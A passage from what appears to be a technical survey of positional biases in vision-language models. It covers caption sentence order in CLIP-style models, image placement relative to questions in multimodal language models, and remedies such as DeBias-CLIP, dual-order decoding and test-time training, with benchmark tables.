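| ViT-B/16 (smallest) | LAION-2B | 26.8% | 46.8% | 20.0 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION-2B | 17.8% | 33.7% | 16.0 |
| ViT-bigG/14 (largest) | LAION-2B | 12.4% | 23.0% | 10.6 |
| ViT-L/14 | DataComp-1B, filtered | 10.7% | 20.1% | 9.4 |
| ViT-L/14 | DFN-2B, filtered | 9.2% | 19.5% | 10.2 |

Both size and filtering reduced the gap, but in every row the models made roughly twice as many errors on the hard photographs as on the easy ones. The better models made fewer errors on both sets, but the factor by which an unfamiliar setting multiplied their errors did not clearly fall. This may explain much of the disagreement. A larger model can recognise more animals in unusual places because it recognises more animals everywhere, and still be misled when an urban background and a traffic light both suggest the wrong kind of car.

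## Position within a caption and within a picture

Long captions, whether written by people or models, usually open with a sentence that sums up the picture and then go through the details. Dual encoders tend to rely on the opening and make poor use of the rest. Pictures have no such fixed order, and their main subject is usually near the middle, but models also treat some parts of a picture differently from others.

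### Early words in a caption

CLIP learned mostly from short captions and makes little use of long ones. *Long-CLIP* (2024) reports that CLIP's recall@1 rose only slowly once captions passed 20 tokens, although its text encoder can read nearly four times as many. Later words may add little information, or CLIP may be bad at using information in later positions.

Lavoie and colleagues tested the second explanation by moving the same words further back. They took the first two sentences of each caption in DOCCI, a set of photographs with long human-written descriptions, and put one to five copies of "This is a photo." in front. This sentence fits every photograph, so it adds no information. Recall@1 fell for all four models: OpenAI's CLIP, a version of CLIP trained on LAION-2B, SigLIP and its successor SigLIP2. The SigLIP models did better than the other two without the extra sentences, but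 one or two copies caused a very large drop. Five copies could push the end of some captions out of SigLIP's 64-token window, but this is less likely to explain the drop with only one copy.

Swapping the first two sentences tests the same thing without adding text. On DOCCI, all four models did worse after the swap, and SigLIP2 lost the most, at 8.5 points. On Urban1k, a set of 1,000 street scenes, OpenAI's CLIP hardly changed. Many street scenes probably have similar summaries, which would make the second sentence more useful there. When CLIP had to find captions for images, deleting the second sentence lowered its score by 21.5 points on Urban1k, compared with 9.5 on DOCCI. Swapping the sentences on Urban1k therefore moves one important sentence back but brings another forward.

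The SigLIP models depended more on early words than the CLIP models did, even though CLIP's text encoder has a causal mask and SigLIP's does not. A causal mask is therefore not necessary for this bias.

### Why a summary sentence is a shortcut

Long-CLIP (2024) extends CLIP to longer captions. It keeps CLIP's first 20 position encodings and stretches the other 57 by a factor of four, for a total of 248. It then fine-tunes the model on ShareGPT4V, which has 1.2 million images with machine-written captions averaging about 169 tokens. The training loss is the sum of two contrastive losses, one using the full caption and the other using only its first sentence.

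Suppose a caption begins "An industrial crane at a dock." In a batch of a few hundred random images, probably no other image shows one, so this sentence is enough to find the match. As with the planted codes, the rest of the caption can then lower the loss only slightly. This opening summary is also the easiest part for CLIP to use, because it resembles the short captions CLIP was trained on and occupies the same early positions. Long-CLIP's separate loss for the first sentence further rewards relying on it.

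After this training, Long-CLIP's vector for an image was on average slightly more similar to the vector for its summary (0.320) than to the vector for its full caption (0.308). When Lavoie and colleagues then swapped the first and fourth sentences of the full DOCCI captions, recall@1 for finding images fell by 9.7 points. Removing the first sentence lowered it by 17.1 points.

Swapping sentences gives better evidence of a positional prior than removing the summary, because removal also takes away information while the swap keeps every word. The swap may still break a few references, since a fourth sentence moved earlier can mention "the platform" before another sentence has introduced it.

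### Training without the summary

Lavoie and colleagues' remedy, DeBias-CLIP, changes the captions and leaves the network as it is. The following caption, adapted from one of their examples, shows how it works:

"An industrial crane at a dock. A platform supports the crane. Two shipping containers stand below it. Three oil containers stand at the bottom right. The sky is clear."

1. The full caption remains one of the two training texts, as in Long-CLIP.
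2. The second text starts as the caption without its summary, which leaves four sentences.
3. The program picks a random number of these sentences and puts them in random order. It might choose two: "The sky is clear. Two shipping containers stand below it."
4. Blank padding tokens normally fill the unused positions at the end. The program moves a random number of them to the front, just after the marker that opens the text. If it moves 90, the first word shifts from position 2 to position 92.
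5. The model computes a contrastive loss for each text and combines them:

$$\mathcal{L}=\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{sampled}}+(1-\lambda)\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{full}}$$

The sampled text makes the model use details to match the picture, and the padding trains it on later positions. The weight λ has to be small. Retrieval was best at 0.1 with short captions and at 0.25 with long ones, and higher values made both worse.

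The table shows recall@1 for image retrieval as Lavoie and colleagues added changes one at a time, keeping the earlier ones. MS-COCO and Flickr30k have short captions, and the other two datasets have long ones.

| Training | MS-COCO | Flickr30k | Urban1k | DOCCI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP, one pass through the data | 40.4% | 34.1% | 79.5% | 71.4% |
| Three passes | 40.6% | 33.9% | 82.7% | 75.2% |
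| Summary dropped from the second text | 42.2% | 35.7% | 92.6% | 80.9% |
| Random sentences | 41.9% | 35.8% | 92.5% | 80.8% |
| Padding in front (DeBias-CLIP) | 43.0% | 36.6% | 93.0% | 79.7% |

Dropping the summary accounts for most of the improvement. Random selection by itself made almost no difference, while padding raised scores by about a point with short captions and lowered them by about a point on DOCCI. Dropping the summary also helped SmartCLIP, another model for long captions, whose training text had always included the first sentence. Its recall@1 on Urban1k rose from 87.4% to 92.5%, so the benefit is not specific to Long-CLIP's training recipe.

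All these scores are for captions in their original order, so they don't show which step made the model less sensitive to order. The full method clearly reduced that sensitivity, since swapping the first and fourth sentences lowered the score of the model based on OpenAI's CLIP by 3.5 points instead of 9.7. The drop was still 6.1 points for the version based on SigLIP and 6.5 for the one based on SigLIP2, which Lavoie and colleagues take as a sign of bias left over from pre-training.

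They also tested whether changing the network would help. TULIP, another long-caption model, uses rotary position encoding, which represents the distance between tokens instead of giving each position its own learned vector. The table compares it with other models based on the larger version of CLIP, again on DOCCI.

| Model | Points lost, first and fourth sentences swapped | Points lost, first sentence removed |
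|---|---|---|
| Long-CLIP | 8.7 | 18.3 |
| TULIP | 7.3 | 16.1 |
| SmartCLIP | 6.9 | 15.9 |
| DeBias-CLIP | 2.0 | 12.1 |

TULIP did only slightly better than Long-CLIP. In the smaller model, averaging the outputs for all tokens instead of using only the last one increased Long-CLIP's loss after the swap from 10.4 to 11.0 points. Neither design solved the problem, but different captions greatly reduced it.

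DeBias-CLIP still loses 12.1 points without the summary, probably in large part because the summary is informative. Its attention weights suggest that content and position both matter. The summary still received extra attention when it was moved to fourth place, but so did whatever came first.

### Separating position from importance

Wu and Albreiki (2025), in *Positional Bias in Multimodal Embedding Models*, designed a test that separates the two more cleanly. They divided each Urban1k caption into six segments, kept one and replaced the others with padding. They then moved that segment through all six positions and measured how often the model found the right image.

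The experiment measures $R(s,p)$, the recall@1 with only segment $s$, placed at position $p$, for every combination of six segments and six positions. Comparing segments at the same position shows which content is most useful, while comparing positions for the same segment shows the positional prior.

Long-CLIP showed both effects. The caption's first segment was the most useful at any position, and every segment worked best at the start, wherever it originally appeared. Searching with the first segment retrieved the right image 58.1% of the time when it was at the start and 27.8% when it was at the end. Filling the gaps with meaningless Latin text instead of padding gave a similar pattern.

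Wu and Albreiki then retrained Long-CLIP on captions with their sentences in random order. Moving the first segment from start to end now reduced recall@1 from 58.1% to 38.2%. This drop was about a third smaller than before, so the usual order of sentences in captions explains part of the prior. The rest could also come from training rather than the network's design, because Long-CLIP starts from a CLIP model already trained on hundreds of millions of short captions. CLIP itself also did better with early positions on MS-COCO, though the effect was weaker.

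In the same test, TULIP fell from 66% to 6.5% when the first segment moved two places, while Long-CLIP fell only from 58.2% to 48.5%. Wu and Albreiki conclude that rotary encoding makes the bias stronger. But Lavoie and colleagues found TULIP slightly less sensitive to order than Long-CLIP, which makes this doubtful. TULIP is also larger than the Long-CLIP model Wu and Albreiki tested, and was trained differently. A lone segment after a long run of padding is an unusual input, and TULIP may handle it especially badly.

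### The edges and the middle of a picture

Wu and Albreiki applied the same method to pictures, which they divided into seven segments. They kept one segment, moved it to different positions and filled the rest of the picture with a uniform colour. The middle of a photograph was the most informative part, but Long-CLIP did better on five of the seven segments when they were near the beginning or end of the picture than when they were in the middle, especially near the beginning. A prior that only copied where important content usually appears would have favoured the middle.

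SigLIP's image encoder mainly favoured the beginning. Wu and Albreiki suggest that the training loss affects this, since SigLIP judges each image-text pair separately instead of choosing among all the captions in a batch. SigLIP's training data also differ, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the loss. The effect of resolution is clearer. For five of the seven segments, a version of CLIP that takes larger images varied less across positions than the same design with smaller images.

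Another proposed cause is training on image-text pairs. An ordinary ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet labels was about equally accurate wherever the segment was, but CLIP's ResNet-50 was more accurate when the segment was at the beginning or end. Position also affected a transformer trained as part of CLIP much more than one that was not. The ordinary ResNet's stable accuracy suggests that masking alone does not produce the bias. But these comparisons do not isolate the effect of captions, because the CLIP models also learned from different images and classified images by comparing them with text.

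Multimodal language models are similarly uneven. In *Beyond the Vision Encoder*, Zhu, Bai and colleagues (2025) arranged pictures in a three-by-three grid and asked models whether any matched a caption. They used 10,000 image-caption pairs and moved the matching picture through all nine cells.

| Model | Accuracy, worst cell | Accuracy, best cell |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma3n-E4B | 86.8% | 91.6% |
| InternVL3-8B | 81.8% | 87.0% |
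| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 80.0% | 84.2% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 68.0% | 76.2% |
| LLaVA-v1.6-7B | 65.9% | 77.8% |

The cell with the highest accuracy differed between models. Qwen2.5-VL did best with the picture in the cell where Qwen3-VL did worst. Accuracy did not consistently fall with distance from the question, and changing the number of image tokens had little effect on the pattern. Zhu and colleagues therefore doubt that rotary encoding, which can weaken attention between distant tokens, causes the pattern.

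They attribute the bias to the language model's causal mask, which prevents early image tokens from drawing on later ones. In the vision encoder, every patch can draw on every other patch. As evidence, they pasted single pictures at different places on a white background and found that the encoder's output stayed about equally similar to the caption. But Wu and Albreiki measured whether the model ranks the right caption first, and a stable average similarity does not guarantee that it would. The mask also cannot be the whole explanation, because all these models have one but favour different cells.

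Zhu and colleagues' remedy adds a summary of the whole image to each image token, with more added to tokens that carry less information. It raised Gemma3n's average accuracy from 89.3% to 97.1% and nearly removed the differences between grid cells. However, the matching picture was always somewhere in the grid, so the correct answer was always yes. Any change that made the model answer yes more often would also raise accuracy in every cell and narrow the differences between them. The remedy improved results on other benchmarks too, so it probably does more than make the model answer yes more often.

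### Which side models describe first

Chaudhary, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Investigating Spatial Attention Bias in Vision-Language Models*, measured how consistently models describe the left side of an image first, which is not an error in itself. They took 50 pairs of photographs of different objects and placed each pair side by side in both orders, making 100 images. A model that always began with the more interesting object would start on the left exactly half the time.

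Given only the prompt "Describe the image", Qwen2.5-VL-7B started on the left in 97 of 100 cases. AIN did the same, although it was fine-tuned for Arabic, which is read from right to left. Chaudhary and colleagues conclude that reading direction is not the main cause and suspect that the network's design is.

The test is too weak to support that conclusion. *Arabic Multimodal Machine Learning* (2025) describes AIN as a bilingual model built with 3.6 million Arabic and English samples. Its developers also fine-tuned an existing model, as Chaudhary and colleagues acknowledge, so AIN could have retained a bias from earlier training. The instruction was also in English. A better test would compare answers in Arabic and English from a model trained mainly on Arabic.

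Chaudhary and colleagues also checked the annotation guidelines of two large datasets and found no instruction to start on the left. Annotators may still do so without being told, so the order in which training captions name objects would be more informative than the guidelines.

In a second experiment, models were told to describe the pair from left to right or from right to left, and the lengths of the answers were compared. The table gives the average difference in characters, which is positive when the left-to-right answers were longer. In the structured version, the model had to fill in separate fields for the two images.

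| Model | Photographs | Photographs, structured | Screenshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | +472.8 | +33.8 | +30.7 |
| InternVL3-8B | +393.5 | +41.0 | +114.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +54.3 | +41.4 | −7.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | +43.0 | −30.2 | −33.9 |
| Claude 4.5 Haiku | +14.0 | +11.4 | +45.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | +3.3 | −1.9 | −179.7 |

Chaudhary and colleagues treat longer left-to-right answers as a sign of more attention to the left. But the measure counts the whole answer, including the part about the right-hand image, so it may only show that a model responds more fully to the more familiar instruction. Using separate fields removed most of the difference for both InternVL models, which fits this reading. On text-heavy screenshots, GPT-5 Nano wrote more when going from right to left, so there is no general preference for one direction.

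Qwen2.5-VL showed a clearer fault on the screenshots. When told to go from right to left, it usually described the left image first. The average difference in length was only 7.6 characters, so this measure did not detect the fault.

### How a model learns left and right

A model that treated all positions identically could not tell a cup to the left of a plate from a plate to the left of a cup. In *Left-Right Symmetry Breaking in CLIP-style Vision-Language Models*, Yamamoto, Noguchi and Tanizawa (2026) studied how contrastive training leads a model to treat positions differently. Their "images" were rows of ten cells, each containing a number for a kind of object or a zero for the background. Captions took forms such as "17 is on the left of 19".

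A typical experiment used 20 kinds of object. During training, the model saw all of them alone but only 15 in pairs, and the test used pairs of the other five. Small transformers learned to describe these new pairs correctly if training included enough kinds of object. Showing each pair in more arrangements made little difference.

To find out how this worked, the team trained an image encoder with a single layer. It produces one vector for the whole image, based on how much attention each cell receives. The input for each cell is the sum of a vector $E$ for its content and a vector $P$ for its position, so the main part of the attention score splits into four terms:

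$$(E+P)W(E+P)^\top = EWE^\top+EWP^\top+PWE^\top+PWP^\top$$

$W$ contains learned weights. In models that had learned the relation, the second term rose or fell steadily from one end of the row to the other. One attention head (a part of the layer with its own weights) favoured the object on the right, whatever it was, and the other three favoured the one on the left.

The reason such a slope is needed follows from a short calculation. Suppose that object X is on the left and Y is on the right. Let $T$ be the part of X's lead in attention that comes from what the objects are, and $\Pi$ the part that comes from where they stand. The left object's lead is $\Pi+T$. After the objects trade places, the left object is Y, and its lead is $\Pi-T$. A head favours the same side both times only if these have the same sign:

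$$(\Pi+T)(\Pi-T)>0\quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad|\Pi|>|T|$$

Position therefore has to outweigh identity. When Yamamoto and colleagues removed the sloping term from a trained model, its accuracy fell to nearly 50%. The model still identified which two objects were present, but its accuracy on their order was close to chance. Models that had not learned the relation did not have this slope.

The same mechanism appeared in four-by-four images, where accuracy on new pairs reached 98%. The team has not shown that the mechanism operates in models trained on photographs, but the experiment does show that a contrastive loss can teach left and right. CLIP's poor results on spatial relations in ARO are therefore probably due more to its training data than to its contrastive loss.

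This kind of learning is much more useful on the artificial data than on web captions. Every pair of objects appears in both orders, so the reversed caption is sometimes among the wrong choices. With the typical settings and random batches of 50, this would happen for a given image about one time in five. A random batch of web captions will rarely contain a caption that describes the same two objects in reverse.

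### Default coordinates

Some multimodal language models have to give an exact position, such as where on a screen a program should click. They write the coordinates as digits, which gives them another way to rely on learned priors. In *Mitigating Coordinate Prediction Bias from Positional Encoding Failures*, Tao, Wang and colleagues (2025) shuffled the position encodings of image patches in two Qwen2.5-VL models, so the models received the patches' content but not their correct locations.

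Without reliable information about location, the models' predicted points clustered around a small set of default coordinates. On average, two predicted points were about 0.16 of the image's diagonal apart, compared with 0.40 to 0.44 when the encodings were intact. Two random points in a square would be about 0.37 diagonals apart on average. Tao and colleagues give this baseline as 0.52, which is the average distance in side lengths. They saw similar clusters of errors on large, unaltered images and argue that position encodings become less reliable at high resolution.

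Their remedy, Vision-PE Shuffle Guidance (VPSG), corrects for these defaults without any further training:

1. The model processes the image normally and gives each possible next token $v$ a probability $p_A(v)$.
2. It also processes several copies with shuffled position encodings. Averaging the logarithms of their probabilities gives $\log p_B(v)$, an estimate of what the model would write by default.
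3. If the next token is a digit, VPSG lowers the score of digits that are likely by default:

$$\text{score}(v)=\log p_A(v)-\alpha\log p_B(v)$$

4. The strength α is 0.55 for the first digit of each coordinate and shrinks by a factor of 0.4 for each further digit. Brackets and commas keep their original probabilities.

Suppose the normal run gives the digit 1 a probability of 0.5 and the digit 6 a probability of 0.4, while the shuffled runs give them 0.6 and 0.05. The correction makes 6 about three times as likely as 1. The formula can also overcorrect. A digit with a normal probability of only 0.02 would rank above both if its default probability were 0.0001.

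Tao and colleagues tested VPSG on ScreenSpot-Pro, which has 1,581 targets in screenshots of professional software. The average target covers 0.07% of the screen.

| Method | Qwen2.5-VL-3B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B |
|---|---|---|
| No correction | 11.6% | 18.5% |
| VPSG | 13.3% | 19.1% |
| VPSG with one shuffled run | 13.0% | 18.6% |
| VPSG with the same strength for every digit | 11.9% | 18.2% |

The gains amount to about 27 more correct targets for the smaller model and nine or ten for the larger one. The correction had to be weakened after the first digit, because the larger model did worse with a constant correction than with none. The first digit usually decides the general area of the screen, so a default can cause the largest error at that digit. Later digits set the exact point, and the model is less certain about them, so a strong correction can easily make them wrong. The small overall gain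 suggests that default coordinates cause only a minority of the errors on this benchmark, or that VPSG removes only a small part of their effect.

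## Whether the image comes before or after the question

A prompt for a multimodal language model can put the image before or after the question. In most of the open models that researchers have tested, the order often changes the answer, although it should not, since the content is the same. These models are usually more accurate when the image comes first.

### What each token can draw on

Suppose a photograph shows an adult and a child running, and the question is "Is the adult chasing the child?" Because the causal mask hides later tokens, the model can use whichever comes first, the photograph or the question, when it processes the other, but not the reverse.

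| Tokens | Image first | Image last |
|---|---|---|
| Image | Earlier image tokens | The question and earlier image tokens |
| Question | The image and earlier words | Earlier words only |
| Answer | The whole prompt | The whole prompt |

When the image comes before the question, the model's vector for a question word such as "chasing" can reflect who is behind whom in the photograph. When the image comes after the question, that vector is the same for every photograph, but the image's vectors can reflect the question. The answer comes after both, so the causal mask lets it attend to all of the image and the question in either order.

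Most experiments have found that prompts work better when the image comes before the question. One might expect the reverse, since a person who hears the question first knows what to look for in the picture.

### How large the gap is

Tan, Chu and colleagues (2024), in *Order Matters*, found that multimodal models favour the beginning and end of their input. Moving important content to these positions raised scores on visual questions by 17.8% on average. Gan, Song and colleagues, in *Mitigating Vision-Text Order Bias in Vision-Language Models* (2026), tested two sizes of Qwen2.5-VL on eight benchmarks, changing only the image's position in the prompt. Moving the image from first to last lowered the larger model's average accuracy from 62.2% to 53.4% and the smaller one's from 56.6% to 48.5%. The main exception was MuirBench, whose questions involve several images. On that benchmark, the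 smaller model scored 3.5 points higher with the images last, and the larger one scored about the same either way.

An older model, Idefics2, fell from 75.1% to 29.5% on MMBench and from 30.2% to 17.3% on MMStar. Random guessing would score about 25% on MMStar, so some of Idefics2's answers were probably unreadable, not just wrong.

Gan and colleagues also moved the image through the text in steps of a tenth of its length, using these three models and InternVL2-2B. Accuracy was highest with the image at the start, lower with it at the end and lowest in between. They attribute the recovery at the end to the image being close to the answer. But inserting an image after a fixed share of the text can split a sentence or a list of options, which could also explain the low scores in the middle.

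Not every model has this gap. *Ask Twice, Look Twice* (Abhinandan, Galeotti et al., 2026) compared the two orders in five models. Its NaturalBench results are reported as group accuracy, which credits a group of related questions only if every answer is right. Qwen2.5-VL-7B scored 27.7% with the image first and 10.2% with it last, and Qwen3-VL-8B scored 35.1% and 27.0%. LLaVA-1.5 answered "Yes" to everything when the image came last. Gemma-3-27B did about equally well in both orders, at 22.6% and 23.2%. It was the largest of the five but was also trained differently, so the comparison does not show why it was unaffected.

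Putting the text first can also strengthen a language prior. *Beyond Perception Errors* (Alam, 2026) asked models who had won or lost finished board games, under normal rules or reversed ones where, for example, three in a row loses. With the image first, ten open models averaged 60.2% accuracy under normal rules and 47.0% under reversed rules. With the text first, they averaged 66.2% and 44.8%. Overall accuracy was slightly higher with the text first, but the models followed the familiar rules more often even when the prompt reversed them. The order effect largely disappeared when the models reasoned step by step.

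### Why the image-last order does worse

Asking the question first does change how the model represents the image, as expected. Abhinandan and colleagues compared the vectors for image patches in Qwen3-VL-8B with those for the same image shown alone. The average cosine similarity was 0.91 when the question came after the image and 0.86 when it came before. In one example, patches that the model had associated with words such as "boy" and "running" became associated with "ahead" and "chase", in line with the question, but the model still gave the wrong answer.

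The problem seems to be that the model makes too little use of the question when the image comes after it. The share of the answer's attention that went to the question peaked at 6.8% with the image last and 14.8% with the image first. These figures come from 150 questions that the model got right only with the image first, so they may not be typical.

To test which parts of the prompt the answer depends on, the team blocked the answer's attention to one part at a time in another 250 yes-or-no cases, chosen regardless of whether the model got them right. The table shows the change in accuracy in percentage points.

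| Attention blocked | Image first | Image last |
|---|---|---|
| From the answer to the question | −5.6 | +0.4 |
| From the answer to the image | 0.0 | −9.6 |
| From the answer to random text of the same length | −0.8 | +0.4 |

When the image comes first, the question's tokens have already gathered information from it, so the model can answer without direct access to the image. When the image comes last, the answer relies directly on the image and hardly on the question. Accuracy on this sample was almost the same in both orders, at 58.8% and 57.6%, so the experiment doesn't show how much of the usual accuracy gap this difference in processing causes.

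Gupta and Gandelsman (2026), in *Test-Time Training for Modality Order Consistency in Vision-Language Models*, used activation patching, which copies part of a network's internal activity from one run into another, to look for the layers where the image-last order goes wrong. They ran InternVL2-8B on the same question in both orders. They then copied the final prompt token's vector at one layer from the image-first run into the image-last run and let the remaining layers run as usual. If the answer became correct, the copied vector contained what the image-last run had lacked.

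For 487 of MMStar's 1,500 questions, the model was right only with the image first. Copying the final token's vector from the image-first run into the question-first run rarely corrected these answers before layer 17, but the success rate rose sharply around layers 18 to 20 and then levelled off. Qwen3-VL-8B showed a similar pattern. Gupta and Gandelsman conclude that the failure is concentrated in the middle layers. A more cautious interpretation is that these layers are where the final token in the image-first run acquires the information needed for the right answer. The fault could begin earlier, in the image or question tokens, which this method leaves unchanged.

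If the model has trouble using a question that is far from the answer, repeating the question after the image should help. Abhinandan and colleagues found that this closes most of the gap and adds only a few tokens. Repeating the image as well, in the order image, question, image, question, worked best. The second copy of the image can attend to the whole first copy, but it adds hundreds of tokens. On Winoground, repeated prompts beat the better of the two ordinary orders by up to 19 points in group accuracy.

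### Dual-order contrastive decoding

Gan and colleagues' remedy, dual-order contrastive decoding, runs the model on both orders and combines its predictions as it writes:

1. The program builds an image-first and an image-last prompt from the same image and text.
2. The model processes both and gives every possible next token $v$ a probability in each, $p_{\text{first}}(v)$ and $p_{\text{last}}(v)$.
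3. The program keeps the 16 tokens that are most probable in the image-last order.
4. It scores each of them as follows, normally with $\beta=0.5$:

$$\text{score}(v)=(1-\beta)\log p_{\text{last}}(v)+\beta\log p_{\text{first}}(v)$$

5. It adds the token with the highest score to both sequences and repeats the process until the answer is complete.

Suppose option A has a probability of 0.5 and option B 0.3 when the image comes last, and 0.1 and 0.8 when it comes first. With β at 0.5, ranking by the score is the same as ranking by the square root of the product of an option's two probabilities. This is 0.22 for A and 0.49 for B, so the model answers B. Despite its name, the method averages the two sets of predictions, whereas VPSG, the correction for default coordinates, subtracts one from the other.

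The table gives accuracy for Qwen2.5-VL-7B.

| Benchmark | Image first | Image last | Image last, with dual-order decoding |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMStar | 62.4% | 45.8% | 62.6% |
| MMBench | 83.2% | 72.9% | 82.8% |
| MuirBench | 45.4% | 45.2% | 47.3% |
| RealWorldQA | 69.0% | 61.7% | 68.6% |
| VLMs-are-Blind | 31.4% | 28.7% | 33.5% |
| ScienceQA-IMG | 87.3% | 75.5% | 87.4% |
| MMMU-Pro | 35.8% | 31.8% | 37.8% |
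| AI2D | 82.8% | 65.2% | 83.0% |

The method raised the average image-last score by 9.5 points. It needs no training, but the language model has to process two sequences instead of one. It also requires an image-first version of the prompt, which is almost as accurate on its own. The method's average advantage over that version was 0.7 points for this model and 1.5 for the smaller one.

Gan and colleagues also report success with the image in the middle of the text, but that result is hard to interpret. Their uncorrected scores for the middle and last positions are identical for both models on all seven benchmarks, which suggests a copying error. They also report using β = 1 for this test, which means that the image-first order alone determines which candidate is chosen, so the score should be close to the image-first one.

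The bias has been attributed largely to training data in which images usually come first. Fine-tuning on more interleaved text and images did not remove it, and average accuracy with the image last fell slightly for both models. But one fine-tuning experiment is weak evidence that training cannot solve the problem.

### Test-time training

Gupta and Gandelsman instead adjust the model's weights separately for each question. Their method is a form of test-time training, which means training on the test input without knowing the right answer:

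1. The model processes the question in both orders, which gives two sets of probabilities for the answer options.
2. The program treats the image-first probabilities as a fixed target and measures how far the image-last ones are from it:

$$\mathcal{L}=\sum_a p_{\text{first}}(a)\log\frac{p_{\text{first}}(a)}{p_{\text{last}}(a)}$$

3. It changes the weights in a block of middle layers slightly to reduce this difference.
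4. It computes the image-first probabilities again with the new weights and repeats the update, for three to five updates in total.
5. The model answers the question, and the program restores the original weights before the next one.

The sum in step 2 runs over the answer options $a$ and is zero when the two orders give the same probabilities. The table shows accuracy before and after this training.

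| Model | Benchmark | Image first, before | Image first, after | Image last, before | Image last, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL2-8B | MMStar | 61.6% | 62.3% | 35.5% | 61.5% |
| InternVL2-8B | RealWorldQA | 61.8% | 62.1% | 38.2% | 60.0% |
| InternVL2-8B | AI2D | 83.6% | 83.6% | 64.5% | 83.0% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | MMStar | 62.1% | 62.7% | 45.3% | 58.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | RealWorldQA | 67.8% | 68.4% | 60.0% | 64.1% |
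| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | AI2D | 84.5% | 84.5% | 69.3% | 82.3% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | MMStar | 63.9% | 65.1% | 44.9% | 64.4% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | RealWorldQA | 71.6% | 72.8% | 65.5% | 70.7% |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | AI2D | 88.0% | 88.5% | 78.5% | 87.0% |

Without an image, InternVL2 scored 29.2% on MMStar. Putting the image at the end of the prompt raised its score by only about six points, compared with 32 when the image came at the start. Training closed nearly all of this gap.

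Image-first accuracy also rose in seven of the nine cases, which is more surprising because the loss only pushes the image-last predictions towards the image-first ones. Both orders use the same weights, so an update meant for one also changes the other. Gupta and Gandelsman suggest that each update also improves the image-first predictions, which then serve as a better target for the next update. To test this, they kept the original target throughout. InternVL2's image-last accuracy on MMStar then reached only 43.9%, and its image-first accuracy fell by 0.1 points. Training each order towards the other was also much less effective, with image-last accuracy reaching 45.3% and image-first accuracy falling by 0.3 points.

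These tests show that updating the target matters, but they do not fully explain the image-first gains. If the model only became more confident in the options it already preferred, its accuracy would stay the same. The gains are also small. InternVL2's gain of 0.7 points on MMStar is about ten questions.

The choice of layers made little difference. On MMStar, InternVL2's image-last accuracy rose by 25.2 to 26.2 points, whichever of six blocks between layers 5 and 24 was used. The training results therefore give only weak support to the idea that the failure occurs in a narrow band of layers.

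Like dual-order decoding, the method needs the image-first prompt. It also needs access to the model's weights and several updates for every question, so putting the image first takes far less computation where that is possible. Reasoning before answering also reduces the gap. In a version of Qwen3-VL-8B that reasons first, the gap shrank from 19.0 to 7.2 points on MMStar, but only from 6.1 to 5.0 on RealWorldQA. Order hardly mattered when InternVL2 wrote one-sentence captions for 500 photographs. With the image first, 6.8% of the captions mentioned absent objects, compared with 7.2% with the image last, a difference of two captions.

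### Choosing an option without writing text

Some systems use a language model only to choose from a list. Jev, which the company TypeSafe AI introduced in September 2026, works this way. The model processes the prompt once, and the program looks only at the scores $z_1,\ldots,z_K$ that it gives to the option letters as the next token. The probability of option $j$ is

$$p_j=\frac{e^{z_j}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K}e^{z_k}}$$

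Zhang (2026), in *Where the Image Sits*, applied this method to seven open models, four of them from the Qwen family, using 300 questions from each of six datasets. Zhang put the image in four places and counted how often each model's choice differed from its choice with the image first.

| Place of the image | Changed choices | Accuracy, all models | Accuracy, Qwen | Accuracy, others |
|---|---|---|---|---|
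| Before the instruction | – | 70.8% | 74.5% | 65.8% |
| Between instruction and question | 4.2% | 70.9% | 74.7% | 65.7% |
| Between question and options | 18.5% | 67.4% | 73.4% | 59.4% |
| After the options | 41.0% | 52.2% | 64.8% | 35.3% |

Average accuracy did not recover when the image came at the end, so there was no U-shape. In a separate test, Zhang inserted the image after a fixed share of the text, as Gan and colleagues had done. The Qwen models averaged 62.6% with the image three quarters of the way through the text and 64.8% with it at the end. The other models showed no such dip. Interrupting the text at an awkward place may therefore explain part of the low point in the U-shaped curve, at least for the Qwen models.

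Accuracy was lowest when the image came at the end, even though it was then only 4 to 6 tokens from the answer, compared with about 45 to 51 when it came at the start. This also casts doubt on the idea that placing an image near the answer helps. The large losses outside the Qwen family may partly reflect unfamiliar input. The standard prompt format for the two LLaVA models always puts the image first, so Zhang had to move the image tokens by hand.

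Moving the image can change many of a model's answers while barely changing its score. On the full EuroSAT set of 2,700 satellite images, Qwen3-VL-8B scored 55.2% with the image first and 55.1% with it last, but 30.9% of its choices changed.

One control replaced each image with a plain grey one of the same size. If position mattered only because of what the image shows, moving a grey image should not change any choices. The table shows how many changed on A-OKVQA, a set of questions about everyday photographs, when Zhang moved the image from first to last.

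| Model | Real photograph | Grey image |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-4B | 13.0% | 18.7% |
| Idefics3-8B | 71.7% | 39.0% |
| LLaVA-OneVision-7B | 40.7% | 46.7% |
| LLaVA-NeXT-7B | 65.7% | 61.7% |

Moving a block of image tokens can therefore change how a model handles the text, even when the image is blank. But a model shown a blank image has to guess, and small disturbances can easily change a guess, so the grey-image figures do not measure how much of the effect with real photographs is independent of their content. On EuroSAT, either all of the choices changed when the grey image moved or none did. Every EuroSAT question has the same ten options, so the grey-image prompts were probably identical, which would make each result a single observation.

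In another control, Zhang tested whether a preference for certain letters could explain the effect by changing the options' letters but not their order. Moving the image from first to last then changed 41.2% of choices, compared with 41.0% with the original letters. Zhang concludes that letter preference and image position are separate effects.

That result alone does not distinguish between the explanations. If a model defaulted to one letter when the image came last, moving the image would change many of its choices however the letters were assigned. Changing the letters altered 39.3% of choices with the image last but only 15.5% with it first, which suggests that some models were doing this. In a test on two datasets, the model instead judged each option separately with a yes-or-no question. Moving the image still changed 42.3% of its choices, so letter preference cannot be the whole explanation.

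Zhang's proposed remedy averages the probabilities from prompts with the image in the two earliest positions, before and after the instruction. Its accuracy was 71.1%, compared with 70.8% for the image-first prompt alone, but it takes twice the computation. Only 2.3% of its choices differed from the image-first ones, as expected given that the two placements already agreed on 95.8%. The method avoids the problematic image-last order instead of correcting it. An adaptation of dual-order decoding did worse than the image-first prompt, scoring 68.0% with equal weights and 70.6% with three quarters of the weight on the image-first order.

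### The order of answer options and other inputs

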